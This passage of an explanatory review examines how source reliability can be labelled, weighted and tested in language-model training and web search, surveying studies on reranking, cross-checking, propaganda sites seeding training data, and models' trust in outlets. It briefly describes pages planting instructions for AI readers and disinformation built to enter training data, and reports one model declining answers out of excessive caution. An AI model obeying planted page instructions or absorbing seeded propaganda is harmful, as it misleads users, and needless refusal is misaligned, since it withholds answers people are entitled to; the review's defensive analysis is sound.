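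The only direct comparison used scores for educational value, not reliability. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, took the scores that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had given each page and compared two versions, one rounded to whole numbers and one to a tenth of a point. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and averaged nine tests:

| Label | Average test score |
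|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Score with three levels | 46.6% |
| Score to a tenth of a point | 47.3% |

The detailed score helped almost as much as the address, but the rough score didn't help at all. Combining the address with the detailed score sped up early learning, but the advantage later faded. In the earlier study by Fan and colleagues, adding the three-level score to the address removed the address's benefit.

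This is a reason to be careful with Wikipedia's ratings, which have only a few levels. But these tests measured general knowledge, and every page had already passed a filter for educational content. A rough label might not improve scores on those tests but could still teach a model to doubt a hoax site.

Scores have an advantage when a new site appears, because a developer can mark it as unrated until someone has checked it. If the label is a domain name instead, the model can't have learned anything about a domain that didn't exist during training, and the made-up quiz site suggests that it may judge the domain by its name. A hoax site called something like "health-fact-check.org" could exploit this.

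A score still works only if the model understands it, and ordinary models do badly at this. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, two models moved further towards an answer when it came from a predictor said to be right 1% of the time than when it came from one said to be right 5%. Training on scored documents might fix that, but only if the model sees enough checked claims to learn what each score means.

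Either kind of label is also easy to fake if it is ordinary text, since anyone could write "reliability: 95%" at the top of a web page. Fan and colleagues enclosed their labels between two special tokens. If a developer stripped those tokens from web pages and users' messages, the model would see a label between them only when the developer had put it there.

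## Weighing sources when a model searches

An assistant that searches the web can read pages published long after its training ended. It also gets each page's web address, so a developer can look up the source's reliability label before the model reads the page.

Suppose someone in an invented town called Millbrook asks an assistant whether the tap water contains unsafe levels of lead. A typical system answers in five steps, and the developer can take reliability into account at each one:

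1. A language model turns the question into search queries, and a search engine returns a list of pages. The developer can block some sites or search only approved ones.
2. The system ranks the pages and keeps the top few. The developer can raise or lower a page's score according to its source.
3. The system compares what the pages say. The developer can make reliable sources count for more when they disagree.
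4. The model reads the pages and writes an answer. The developer can attach a label to each page and give the model general instructions about weighing sources.
5. The user sees the answer and its citations. The developer can show a rating beside each citation.

Later steps can't make up for a bad search. If the search engine doesn't return the state laboratory's test results, no source weight can move them up the list. In *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026) asked three assistants where political parties in the United States and Japan stood on various issues. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly ever cited the Republican Party's own websites, and an ordinary web search for the same questions also returned few of them. (They used Brave's search engine as a stand-in because the companies don't disclose which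 ones they use.) A developer unhappy with an assistant's sources should therefore look at its search queries before adjusting weights.

### Ranking pages by source as well as subject

Search systems often turn the question and each page into lists of numbers and measure how similar they are. This finds pages on the right subject, whether or not they are accurate. The simplest way to add reliability is to multiply each page's similarity by a source weight, which the developer might base on ratings licensed from a company such as NewsGuard:

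| Page | Similarity to the question | Source weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous blog post about Millbrook's water | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| State laboratory's test report | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

The blog post would come first on similarity alone, but with the weights it loses to the laboratory report.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this method on 120 health documents, including ten they had written to contain false or misleading medical claims. They set the weights by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research to 0.30 for AI-generated text. For each of ten questions, the system found the 15 most similar documents, multiplied their scores by the weights and kept the five with the highest scores. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72, or from 2.4 documents to 3.6.

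That is a large improvement, but "relevant" meant only that a document was on the right topic, whether or not it was true. The number of planted documents in the top five fell only from 1.6 to 1.4, even though all ten belonged to source types with low weights. It fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. The researchers suggest that the weights sometimes pushed down harmless low-rated pages and let planted ones take their place. Planted documents were harder to keep out when false labels made them look more reputable. With only ten questions, the researchers didn't test for statistical significance. The results are good evidence that source weights change what a model reads, but much weaker evidence that they protect it from falsehoods.

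Multiplication can also favour a reliable page that doesn't answer the question. Suppose the Millbrook newspaper has a detailed story about the water, with a similarity of 0.90 and a weight of 0.5, so it scores 0.45. A peer-reviewed article about lead poisoning in general, with a similarity of 0.50 and a weight of 0.95, scores 0.475 and ranks higher, even though it doesn't mention Millbrook.

A developer can avoid this by discarding pages below a minimum similarity before applying the weights, or can soften the weights by taking their square roots. With square-rooted weights, the newspaper scores 0.64 and the general article 0.49, while the laboratory report still scores higher than the blog post, 0.66 to 0.58.

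A source weight affects only which pages the model reads, and it isn't the probability that a source is right. If a blog post ranks in the top five results, the model receives it as ordinary text unless the developer also provides an estimate of how often the blog is right.

### Estimating reliability by cross-checking

Nobody has rated most websites. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate reliability without outside labels, by comparing sources with each other:

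1. Choose a set of factual questions. A language model answers each one separately from each source's documents, or gives no answer if a source has nothing relevant.
2. Give every source one vote, and treat the most common answer to each question as correct.
3. Score each source by the share of its answers that matched the winning ones.
4. Hold the vote again with more weight for high-scoring sources, and repeat until the scores settle.

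When a user asks a new question, the system works down from the highest-scoring source until it finds four with relevant documents, then takes a weighted vote.

One test question was when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would begin. Two sources gave November 2018, one gave the correct answer, November 2017, and three had no answer. A simple majority gets this wrong. But the method had estimated the reliability of the two mistaken sources at 0.26 and 0.32 and that of the correct one at 0.89, so the correct answer won by 0.89 to 0.58. (The method rescales these numbers before adding them, which widens the gap.)

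Consulting only a few sources lowers accuracy only slightly. With 1,000 simulated sources, the system answered 78.0% of questions correctly using all of them and 76.8% using four relevant ones, at less than 1% of the cost.

Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on claims by two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news:

| Source | Estimated share of claims that were true | Share according to fact-checks |
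|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| Account on X | 66.0% | 73.8% |

The estimates are close, but the test was fairly easy. The politicians' claims came from PolitiFact, and the system looked for evidence on Google News, where it may well have found articles reporting PolitiFact's verdicts. In that case it was partly relying on fact-checkers. The figures also cover only claims that somebody chose to check. The researchers acknowledge that the method struggles with specialist topics, where there are few other sources to compare. It could also be slow to detect when a reliable source starts publishing falsehoods, for example after someone hacks its account.

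### When several pages repeat one story

Cross-checking works best when sources make their mistakes independently, but websites constantly republish each other's stories.

Suppose a site that is right 60% of the time reports that Millbrook's water is unsafe, and the model had given that a probability of 0.30. The report raises the probability to about 0.39. Then another site copies the story without checking it. The copy adds no evidence, so the probability should stay at 0.39. A system that treats the two reports as independent will raise it to 0.49, and more copies make the error worse:

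| Reports of the same story | Probability if the system counts them as independent | Correct probability if all are copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.39 |

The error grows quickly because the system multiplies the odds by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4) for every report. A weak source's story therefore looks nearly certain after ten copies.

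Often nobody knows whether a site copied a story or investigated it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the second site copied blindly and a 50% chance that it did its own reporting, which is also right 60% of the time. It would repeat the story with probability 0.8 if the story is true (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) and 0.7 if it is false (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4). The second report therefore raises the probability that the story is true only from 0.39 to 0.42.

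Copying can also make less reliable sources score higher than more reliable ones. For example, two newspapers might each be right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, while three websites all republish one news feed that is right 60% of the time. The websites always form the majority, so cross-checking gives the websites a perfect score. Each newspaper scores only 58%, because that is how often it agrees with the feed (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). Voting again with these scores as weights increases the websites' lead.

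A developer can reduce the problem by grouping pages that share long passages, a news agency credit, an owner or an unusual mistake, and giving each group one vote. A newspaper that obtained the test results itself before running the story should get its own vote, even if it heard about the story elsewhere. Having people check a random sample of claims from the biggest groups would also help. In the example, they would find that about 40% of the feed's claims are false, and the feed would lose its perfect score.

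### Scoring passages and single facts

A reliable source can still publish a false sentence, and a rating for the whole source or document won't reveal it. Such errors matter most when an answer takes several steps. To find out who regulates Millbrook's water, for example, a system might look up which company supplies it and then search for that company's regulator. If the first answer is wrong, the second search will be about the wrong company.

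*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores individual facts instead. A language model breaks each document into statements with a subject, a relationship and an object, such as "Millbrook / gets its water from / Lake Arden". Another model gives each statement a credibility score in advance. When a question arrives, the system combines credibility with relevance, keeps the best statements and links them into chains of reasoning. The researchers added misinformation to three collections of multi-step questions, and their method outperformed existing methods on all three.

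The credibility score is the weak point because it comes from a language model's judgement of the statement. A model can recognise as false the claim that lead is harmless, but it has no basis for judging a claim about what last week's test in Millbrook found. Hwang and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier system that judged documents against the model's existing knowledge, arguing that the purpose of searching is to fill gaps in that knowledge. The score is therefore probably most useful for well-established facts, while judging recent or local claims depends more on the source's record.

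Checking claims against more than one kind of evidence can help too. Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, point out that a system that relies on one search engine inherits its gaps and ranking biases. Their system checks each claim in a news summary against the original article, Wikipedia and the open web. Two language models from different companies then judge whether the evidence contradicts the claim, and a third makes small corrections. Xie and Ni report that this made summaries more accurate without much rewriting. But Wikipedia's editors cite news sites, so a false report could appear both on the open web and in Wikipedia, and the agreement between them would be another case of copying.

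### Local stories and low-rated sources

Assistants already find local questions harder. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, asked four assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined. They used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, with some categories of their own, to judge the sources the assistants cited. All four cited a smaller share of credible sources on local claims than on health:

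| Assistant | Credible sources, health | Credible sources, local claims |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 92% | 79% |
| Qwen Chat | 90% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 69% |

Source weights could make answers to local questions worse if they penalise outlets that nobody has rated. In the health test, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave unknown sources a weight of 0.35 and posts by ordinary users 0.40, so an unrated village newspaper would rank below an equally relevant forum post. It would be better to weight an unrated source by the average accuracy of a random sample of similar unrated sites, and to tell the model that nobody has checked that source.

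Sometimes only a low-rated site addresses a question. If the 60% site is the only one to report lead in Millbrook's water, the probability that the water contains lead is about 0.39. That is too low to state the claim as fact but too high to ignore, so the assistant should report the claim, name the site, say that it found no confirmation and tell the user where to find official test results. Omitting the claim because of the site's rating would hide a possible danger, and repeating it without naming the site would make it look better established than it is.

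A lack of coverage by better sources is evidence against a story only if they would have covered it had it been true. Suppose a regional newspaper reports half of all real water scares in towns like Millbrook and never reports false ones. If it hasn't reported a scare, the probability that the scare is real falls from 0.39 to 0.24. If an equally reliable national newspaper covers only one real scare in fifty, a lack of coverage there leaves the probability at about 0.39. A developer who treats a lack of mainstream coverage as disproof will make the most mistakes about small places and specialist subjects.

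### Planted material

Some publishers write for AI systems more than for people. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual language model, describes the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread Russian state propaganda. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data. The report also cites an audit by Sadeghi and Blachez in which ten chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers.

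Vykopal and colleagues found much less evidence of it in citations. They tested four assistants on 20 claims from Russian disinformation campaigns, using six prompts for each claim. The answers included about 130 citations of disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of them linked to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. If those answers cited as many sources as the average answer in the study, only about 2% of their citations were to disinformation sites.

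The two figures measure different things, because an assistant can cite a propaganda site to debunk it, or repeat a false story without citing the site that started it. The audit also tested stories the network was known to spread, so its figure of a third is not the rate for ordinary questions about the war. The network's influence is still uncertain, and the number of articles it publishes measures its effort more than its reach. The network probably has the best chance of influencing answers to obscure questions that few other sites address.

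The developers of TildeOpen removed websites under European Union sanctions, including the Pravda network, from their training data. A search system can block the same sites. This is easy and works well against known sites, but propagandists can register new domains or imitate respectable ones. Mochizuki and Noguchi mention the Doppelganger operation, which created more than 700 fake news sites modelled on real media.

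TildeOpen's developers also filtered Russian-language text by topic. They argue that Russian websites agree on some subjects because the law suppresses other views. Pages that repeat the only legal opinion are not independent sources, however many there are. But a topic filter may also discard accurate Russian pages, and a developer who applies it to one country should be ready to explain why it doesn't apply to others with similar laws.

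### What developers tell their models

Developers also publish general instructions for their models, some of which concern sources. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the company's model, Claude, to show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". It also tells Claude to treat instructions in search results as information, not commands. If a web page tells AI systems to ignore every other source, Claude should treat that as a fact about the page, and presumably as a reason to distrust it.

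The document, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, doesn't define an unreliable website. It lists guidance on how to weight search results of differing reliability as an example of the more specific guidelines Anthropic might give Claude, and adds that the company may use some guidelines in training without publishing them widely. Unpublished guidelines would make it harder to test for partisan bias, because an auditor would have to infer the source weights from the model's answers instead of reading them in a published table.

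Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, though they acknowledge that rules are more transparent and make violations easier to identify. There is a good case for using both to weigh sources. A model could look up reliability estimates in a table and use its judgement where the table is a poor guide, such as when a normally careful newspaper prints an implausible story.

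Under the constitution, Claude should also match its confidence to the evidence, even when that means disagreeing with a government agency or an official scientific body. If a state agency declares Millbrook's water safe but several independent laboratories find lead in it, Claude shouldn't simply repeat the agency's statement. This is sensible because official bodies make mistakes, but it relies heavily on the model's ability to tell strong evidence against an official position from a weak case presented well.

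OpenAI's published commitments are broader. Its *Model Spec* (2025) promises that users of products such as ChatGPT should have easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information". *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a principle called "Seek the truth together", under which models should avoid steering users with an agenda and be objective by default. People of any political party could agree with both, but they would disagree about which sources are trustworthy.

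Written instructions also don't prove that a model follows them. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that nobody had systematically audited whether models follow their developers' published guidelines, and proposes an automated way to do it. To test how a model weighs sources, an auditor could show it the same claim on two websites with different records of accuracy and see whether its answer changes.

### What assistants cite

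In the study by Vykopal and colleagues, which covers the second half of 2025, most of the sources that assistants cited were credible. The results for all 100 claims were:

| Assistant | Sources per answer | Credible | Not credible | Answers that cited a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
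| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |

Even a low rate of bad sources can affect many answers. Only 2% of GPT-5's rated sources were not credible, but it cited so many sources that about one in seven answers included a disinformation site.

These figures probably make the assistants look better than they are. Every claim came from a fact-checking article, so a published verdict usually existed, and fact-checking sites supplied between 16% and 35% of the citations. Most questions that people ask have no such article. The companies have also released newer models since the study.

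GPT-5 spent longer reasoning in 58 of 600 conversations. In those, 85.8% of its sources were credible, compared with 69.8% in the rest. The extra reasoning may have helped it choose sources, but the model decided when to reason longer, so those conversations may also have involved different kinds of questions.

The political lean of citations is harder to interpret, because a count alone can't show whether it reflects accuracy or partisan bias. Vykopal and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Yang of more than 65,000 answers from several companies' systems. Yang found that news citations were concentrated among a few outlets, and that sources classed as left-leaning or centrist often had higher reliability ratings. An assistant that prefers highly rated outlets will therefore tend to cite fewer right-leaning ones.

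Mochizuki and Noguchi looked at the kinds of publisher that assistants cited on political questions in May 2026. For American parties, 67% of GPT-5's citations went to the party's own website. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly cited media and other organisations with an editorial process (59%). Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most likely to cite sites where anyone can publish (13%). A party's website is an excellent source for what the party wants but a poor one for whether its policies work, so citing party websites suits these questions better than many others.

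How often the assistants cited a party's own sites depended on the party. Only 10% of GPT-5's citations on the Republicans were to the party's own sites, compared with 87% for the other four American parties. This gap is not clear evidence of political bias, because the Republicans were the only governing party in the American sample, and the other group combined the Democrats with three small parties that the media rarely cover. Governing parties in Japan showed a weaker version of the same pattern, which suggests that being in power explains at least part of the gap.

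Telling the assistants that the user was conservative or progressive hardly changed the kinds of publisher they cited. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants the same labels to apply to every user. But the researchers put all media outlets in one category, so an assistant could have switched from a left-leaning newspaper to a right-leaning one without changing the result.

Citing a good source doesn't guarantee that the answer reflects it. Vykopal and colleagues had a language model check the factual statements in each answer against the pages the assistant cited. Those pages supported 86% of Perplexity's statements and 74% of Qwen Chat's. When Qwen Chat cited a source that wasn't credible, about 60% of the answer's factual statements rested on such sources.

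Users can catch some of these errors by opening the links. Anthropic's help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* advises people to review the sources Claude cites, because the original pages may contain important context that Claude's summary leaves out. This is good advice, but many people use an assistant so they don't have to read the pages. A short note beside each citation would be easier to use. For the Millbrook question, the notes could show that the laboratory published its own test results, that nobody has rated the blog, and that three of the five news stories are copies of the blog post.

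## Measuring whether a model trusts the right sources

Developers who have filtered, labelled or weighted text by source still need to check whether the finished model relies more on good sources than on bad ones. The available tests give different results, and most of the difference seems to come from the tasks the researchers gave the models. In one test, an outlet's name makes almost no difference to what a model treats as true, while in others the name matters more than the article.

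### How far a source moves a model's answer

Ashkinaze and colleagues asked a model questions with numerical answers, such as what Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils was in 1984. After each answer, they told the model that one of their 132 news sites had given a particular figure and asked what it thought now. The figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. They chose the multiplier independently of the site, so reliable and unreliable sites were wrong equally often.

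They then compared the size of each shift with the site's score on PC1, the composite reliability measure. Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, the rank correlation was only 0.03. The correlation with popularity was 0.07, so the models responded more to a site's popularity than to its reliability, though not much to either.

| Model | Correlation of shift with the site's reliability | Correlation of shift with how much the figure would improve the answer | Correct answers kept when the site was wrong |
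|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at keeping correct answers and at recognising helpful figures, but it was slightly worse at telling good sites from bad ones. Larger models weren't consistently better either. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored a little higher than their "mini" versions, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored the same.

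The correlation of 0.03 slightly understates how well the models did. It pools shifts on questions whose answers differ greatly in size, so even a model that weighed sources sensibly would score well below 1. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore also compared shifts on the same question with the same multiplier. With ties counted as half, the models shifted more for the more reliable site 51% or 52% of the time. If a model either adopts a site's figure or ignores it, 52% means it adopts the more reliable site's figure only about 4 percentage points more often than the less reliable site's.

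A model also shouldn't change its answer when it already knows the right one. In 28% of trials, the model started with the right answer and kept it, which is good behaviour but doesn't show how it judged the source. GPT-5 did this more reliably than older models, so it had fewer chances to show that it could weigh sources. Comparing models only on questions they start out unsure about would measure progress more fairly.

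The models also used outside figures best on the kinds of questions they already answered well. This is a problem for search, which is supposed to fill gaps in a model's knowledge.

The models might have discounted every site because they had only the user's word for what it said. To check this, the researchers told GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that the models themselves had searched the web and found the figure. The results hardly changed. With 2,000 trials for each model and wording, this check could have missed a small improvement but not a large one.

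The subject matter is a more serious limitation. News sites are an odd place to look up Angola's school statistics, so a sensible reader might doubt all 132 of them on that question.

### Recognising a good source and acting on it

A model can fail this test because it misjudges the sites or because it doesn't act on its own judgement. To separate these problems, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again, and told them to shift their answers more for more reliable sites. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with PC1, so the models had a moderately good idea of which sites were reliable. Their shifts had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.09 with PC1, which suggests that both problems contribute.

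The 0.46 may overstate how much the models used their ratings, because they rated each site after seeing its figure. A model that found a figure absurd could have rated the site poorly and ignored the figure for the same reason. Collecting the ratings in a separate conversation would avoid this.

Rating the site first still tripled the main score, from 0.03 to 0.09. Other instructions had different effects:

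- Telling models to weigh the evidence by Bayes' rule also made them respond more to reliability, but they moved too much overall and gave up more correct answers.
- Asking them to check their original answer first helped them keep correct ones.
- Asking them to reason step by step helped them respond to the accuracy of the figure.

All of these are cheap to add to a search system, but 0.09 is still very low.

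Ahdritz and Kleiman found a similar gap between judgement and action with the SMeL Test, which uses invented facts so that a model can't rely on memory. It has three tasks, and in each one the prompt tells the model to discard untrustworthy sources. The table shows the error rates when the bad source was a document in the style of 4chan and the good one, if there was one, was in the style of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*:

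| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only 4chan has the answer | 99.5% | 37.3% | 95.8% | 99.2% |
| Choose *Britannica*'s answer when the two disagree | 10.3% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Write a summary without using 4chan's information | 19.7% | 6.7% | 23.7% | 40.7% |

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, almost always chose *Britannica* over 4chan when the two contradicted each other, so it could clearly distinguish the better source. Yet it used 4chan's information in two-fifths of its summaries, and it nearly always repeated 4chan's answer when there was no alternative. A developer who tested only contradictions would have overestimated how well o3 handles unreliable sources.

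Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning shows one way this happens. While planning a summary, the model wrote that a piece of fan fiction wasn't a factual source. Its reasoning gradually stopped taking this into account, and its summary named a grant programme that existed only in the story.

The SMeL Test's strict scoring can mislead. When only a bad source has the answer, the test counts any answer as an error, even if it includes the source's name and a warning that nothing confirms it. In the task with contradictory sources, the test also counts "I don't know" as an error. On pairs of real news articles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error rate of 24%, but it declined to answer 22% of the time, so nearly all its errors were excessive caution rather than repeated falsehoods. Developers should count these two kinds of error separately because they need different fixes.

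### Which article or product a model picks

An assistant also has to choose which pages to show or summarise. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 fairly small models, including GPT-4.1 mini, on 3,855 news events. For each event, a model received three articles, one each from outlets that AllSides classifies as left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning. Acting as a news editor, it had to pick the article with the best journalistic standards. The researchers showed the outlets' names, hid them or swapped them between articles.

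Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they passed over right-leaning articles more often when they could see the outlets' names. But they often picked a right-leaning article when the researchers put a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name on it. The smallest models chose more evenly, probably because they knew less about the outlets.

The swaps suggest that when a model in a study of political bias recommends mostly left-leaning articles, much of its preference is for the outlets rather than for left-leaning opinions. A preference for outlets calls for a different remedy. Training a model to be more even-handed about taxes or migration, for example, might not change how it rates Fox News.

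The preference for left-leaning and centrist names doesn't prove partisan bias either, because Khan and colleagues didn't measure the outlets' accuracy. Professional ratings put *The New York Times* well above Fox News too, so a model could be following those ratings. Only a comparison of equally accurate outlets would show whether partisan bias plays a part.

The researchers also told the models not to be swayed by "preconceived notions about certain news sources" and to judge only the article. This instruction had little effect and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

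How often an outlet appears in training text doesn't seem to explain its ranking. In ten large collections, Khan and colleagues counted documents that mentioned both an outlet and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News had a high count but a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high rankings. The counts don't reflect what the documents said about each outlet, which probably matters more.

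When models were asked directly which outlets they preferred, their answers did not reliably predict which articles they picked. The form of a source's name also affected their choices. GPT-4.1 nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when shown its full name, but in only 53% when shown its X handle. A test should therefore show sources exactly as the real system does.

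More recent models also respond to source names, at least outside news. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on searches for products, hotels and academic papers. They compared items that met the same requirements and rotated the search results so that every item appeared in every position. All 12 models preferred some websites and avoided others. Most favoured Booking.com, for example, and half avoided Expedia.

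A model's preference for a site could outweigh the quality of the item. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a disfavoured site, models typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. They chose it only 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when they had no clear preference between the sites.

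Some of that difference could reflect qualities the researchers didn't measure, such as a clearer description. Swapping the names removes this problem because the items stay the same. When a product carried the name of a preferred retailer instead of a disfavoured one, GPT-5.6 Luna chose it 27 percentage points more often and Gemini 3.7 Flash chose it 38.5 points more often. For academic papers, the difference was about 14 points for both models.

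These results don't show whether recent models favour accurate news outlets. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-5, so their 0.03 may not apply to later models. Developers can easily repeat the test because its questions and sources are public.

### How training can create a preference

Song and colleagues also showed how a preference for a source can arise. They trained three small models on pairs of products, rewarding them for choosing the one that better met the customer's request. Each product carried the name of an invented retailer. When one retailer's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that retailer 70% to 75% of the time, even when the two products were equally good. When its name appeared on the better product in 20% of the pairs, they chose it about a quarter of the time.

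Training on balanced pairs, in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, reduced the models' preference for Amazon. They chose it over three competitors 54% to 63% of the time before this training and 50% to 52% of the time after.

News outlets could gain or lose favour in the same way during post-training. If outlets on one political side usually accompany the answers that earn a reward, a model could learn to prefer those outlets even when two articles are equally good. But an outlet that is right 95% of the time should get more trust than one that is right 60% of the time, and training that made their names equally likely to accompany a good answer would teach the model to ignore this difference in reliability.

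Song and colleagues found that models often used a retailer's reputation to fill in missing information, for example by assuming that a preferred retailer would be cheap. Showing the same price for both products reduced the preference by 3 to 28 points. Telling the models that the web address had nothing to do with price changed the preference by at most 1.3 points. Telling them that the disfavoured retailer was usually cheap reduced it by 7 to 23 points, but this only replaces one assumption about price with another.

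### When reputation and evidence conflict

*Brand-as-Memory* tests models that can read images. It shows them screenshots of articles on uncontroversial subjects such as transport and public health, changes the outlet's name at the top, and asks, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" It then compares the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no", which can be converted into probabilities. For the main model tested, the probability of "yes" was 99.8% for *The New York Times*, 81% for the *Daily Mail* and 1% for the *National Enquirer*.

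The model's ranking of the eight outlets closely matched Media Bias/Fact Check's factual ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.88. But with so few outlets, the 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. The researchers had chosen four outlets with good reputations and four with poor ones. A model that separated the two groups but ordered the outlets within each at random would have an average correlation of about 0.76, assuming no tied ratings. The result is good evidence that the model can tell *The New York Times* from the *National Enquirer*, but much weaker evidence that it can make finer distinctions. For example, it ranked the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, while the professional ratings put them in the opposite order.

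The researchers then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named people and public records, and the other used anonymous sources and sensational language. The model's average score was equivalent to an 83% probability of "yes" when the anonymously sourced version appeared under a respected outlet's name, and 27% when the version with named sources appeared under a poorly rated outlet's name. Overall, the outlet's reputation had about 1.8 times as much effect as the evidence.

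This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the question was whether the *news source* was credible. A careful person who read one badly sourced article in *The New York Times* might still answer yes. Asking whether the article's main claim was true would have been a fairer test of whether reputation overrides evidence. The model could detect the difference in sourcing. When the researchers asked whether an article cited specific sources, the model's answer depended almost entirely on the article rather than the outlet.

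Five of the seven models in *Brand-as-Memory* gave the outlet's name more weight than the evidence. The web address alone outweighed the evidence in four models. Neither the name of the article's author nor an authority cited in the text outweighed the evidence in any of the seven.

Telling the main model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the outlet's advantage by 89%. This is surprising, because a similar instruction failed for Khan and colleagues. One likely reason is that the instruction in *Brand-as-Memory* had the model judge the article instead of the outlet, and the articles differed in an obvious way. Khan's models had to choose between three professional news reports, where even a slight remaining preference could settle the choice. The two studies also used different models. A developer who relies on an instruction like this should test it on the task the system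 performs.

### Sources the model has never heard of

When a test uses famous outlets, it is hard to tell whether a model can use evidence about reliability or has only learned the outlets' reputations. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* avoids this problem by inventing two people who forecast the level of a river in an imaginary village. The prompt contains 20 weeks of their forecasts and the results. One forecaster was right 18 times and the other 10.

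All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, used this record. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated new river forecasts 16 to 41 points higher when they came from the better forecaster. Five of the models also trusted the better forecaster 18 to 30 points more about the natural causes of local events, such as whether goat pens had caused a fever. But when the same person blamed the fever on spirits, the better record added less than 6 points.

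Suppose a model gives a claim about spirits a probability of 0.05. If it treated the better forecaster as 90% reliable on every subject, the forecaster's endorsement would raise that to 0.32. The models did not do this, and they were probably right, because skill at predicting rivers is weak evidence of knowledge about spirits. A small source effect can therefore reflect good judgement, so a test of reliability should use claims on the subject where the source has a track record.

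The models could also have found the spiritual claims too implausible at the start for the effect to show. The researchers repeated the experiment with a village where everyone accepted that spirits existed, which made the spiritual claims more plausible to the models. The gap between natural and spiritual claims disappeared in one of the five models and remained in the other four.

The forecaster's advantage on natural causes also shrank by 5 to 18 points if he credited his record to a river spirit instead of a measuring post, although his forecasts were equally accurate. In another experiment, the models usually treated a meaningless New Age statement as more credible from a spiritual leader than from a scientist, but usually favored the scientist when the statement used the vocabulary of physics. People in 24 countries had found the scientist more credible on the New Age statements. A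 model can evidently respond to how well a speaker fits a claim, and someone running a careless test could mistake this for a judgement of reliability.

The village experiment used only eight pairs of claims, and none had a correct answer, so it can't show whether the models trusted the forecasters the right amount. But the method would work for news. A tester could invent a newspaper, give the model its record on health stories, and then attribute fact-checked health claims to it.

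### Why the effect is tiny in one test and large in another

Making a model choose between sources magnifies small differences in trust. Suppose a model considers one outlet 90% reliable and another 85%. If it starts by giving a claim a probability of 0.30, a report from the first outlet raises that to 0.79, and a report from the second raises it to 0.71. But if both outlets publish equally good articles and the model has to pick one, it can pick the first outlet every time. The choice would make the model's opinion look like total favouritism, even though a test of its probabilities would show only a modest effect.

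The tests also measure different things. Khan and colleagues and Song and colleagues count any consistent preference for a name as an effect, whether or not the source deserves it. Ashkinaze and colleagues count only the part of the preference that matches PC1. A model with strong but poorly founded preferences among outlets could therefore score highly on a test of preference and near zero on a test of discernment. The models' correlation of 0.41 with PC1 shows that they had some information about reliability, but they used little of it unless instructed to.

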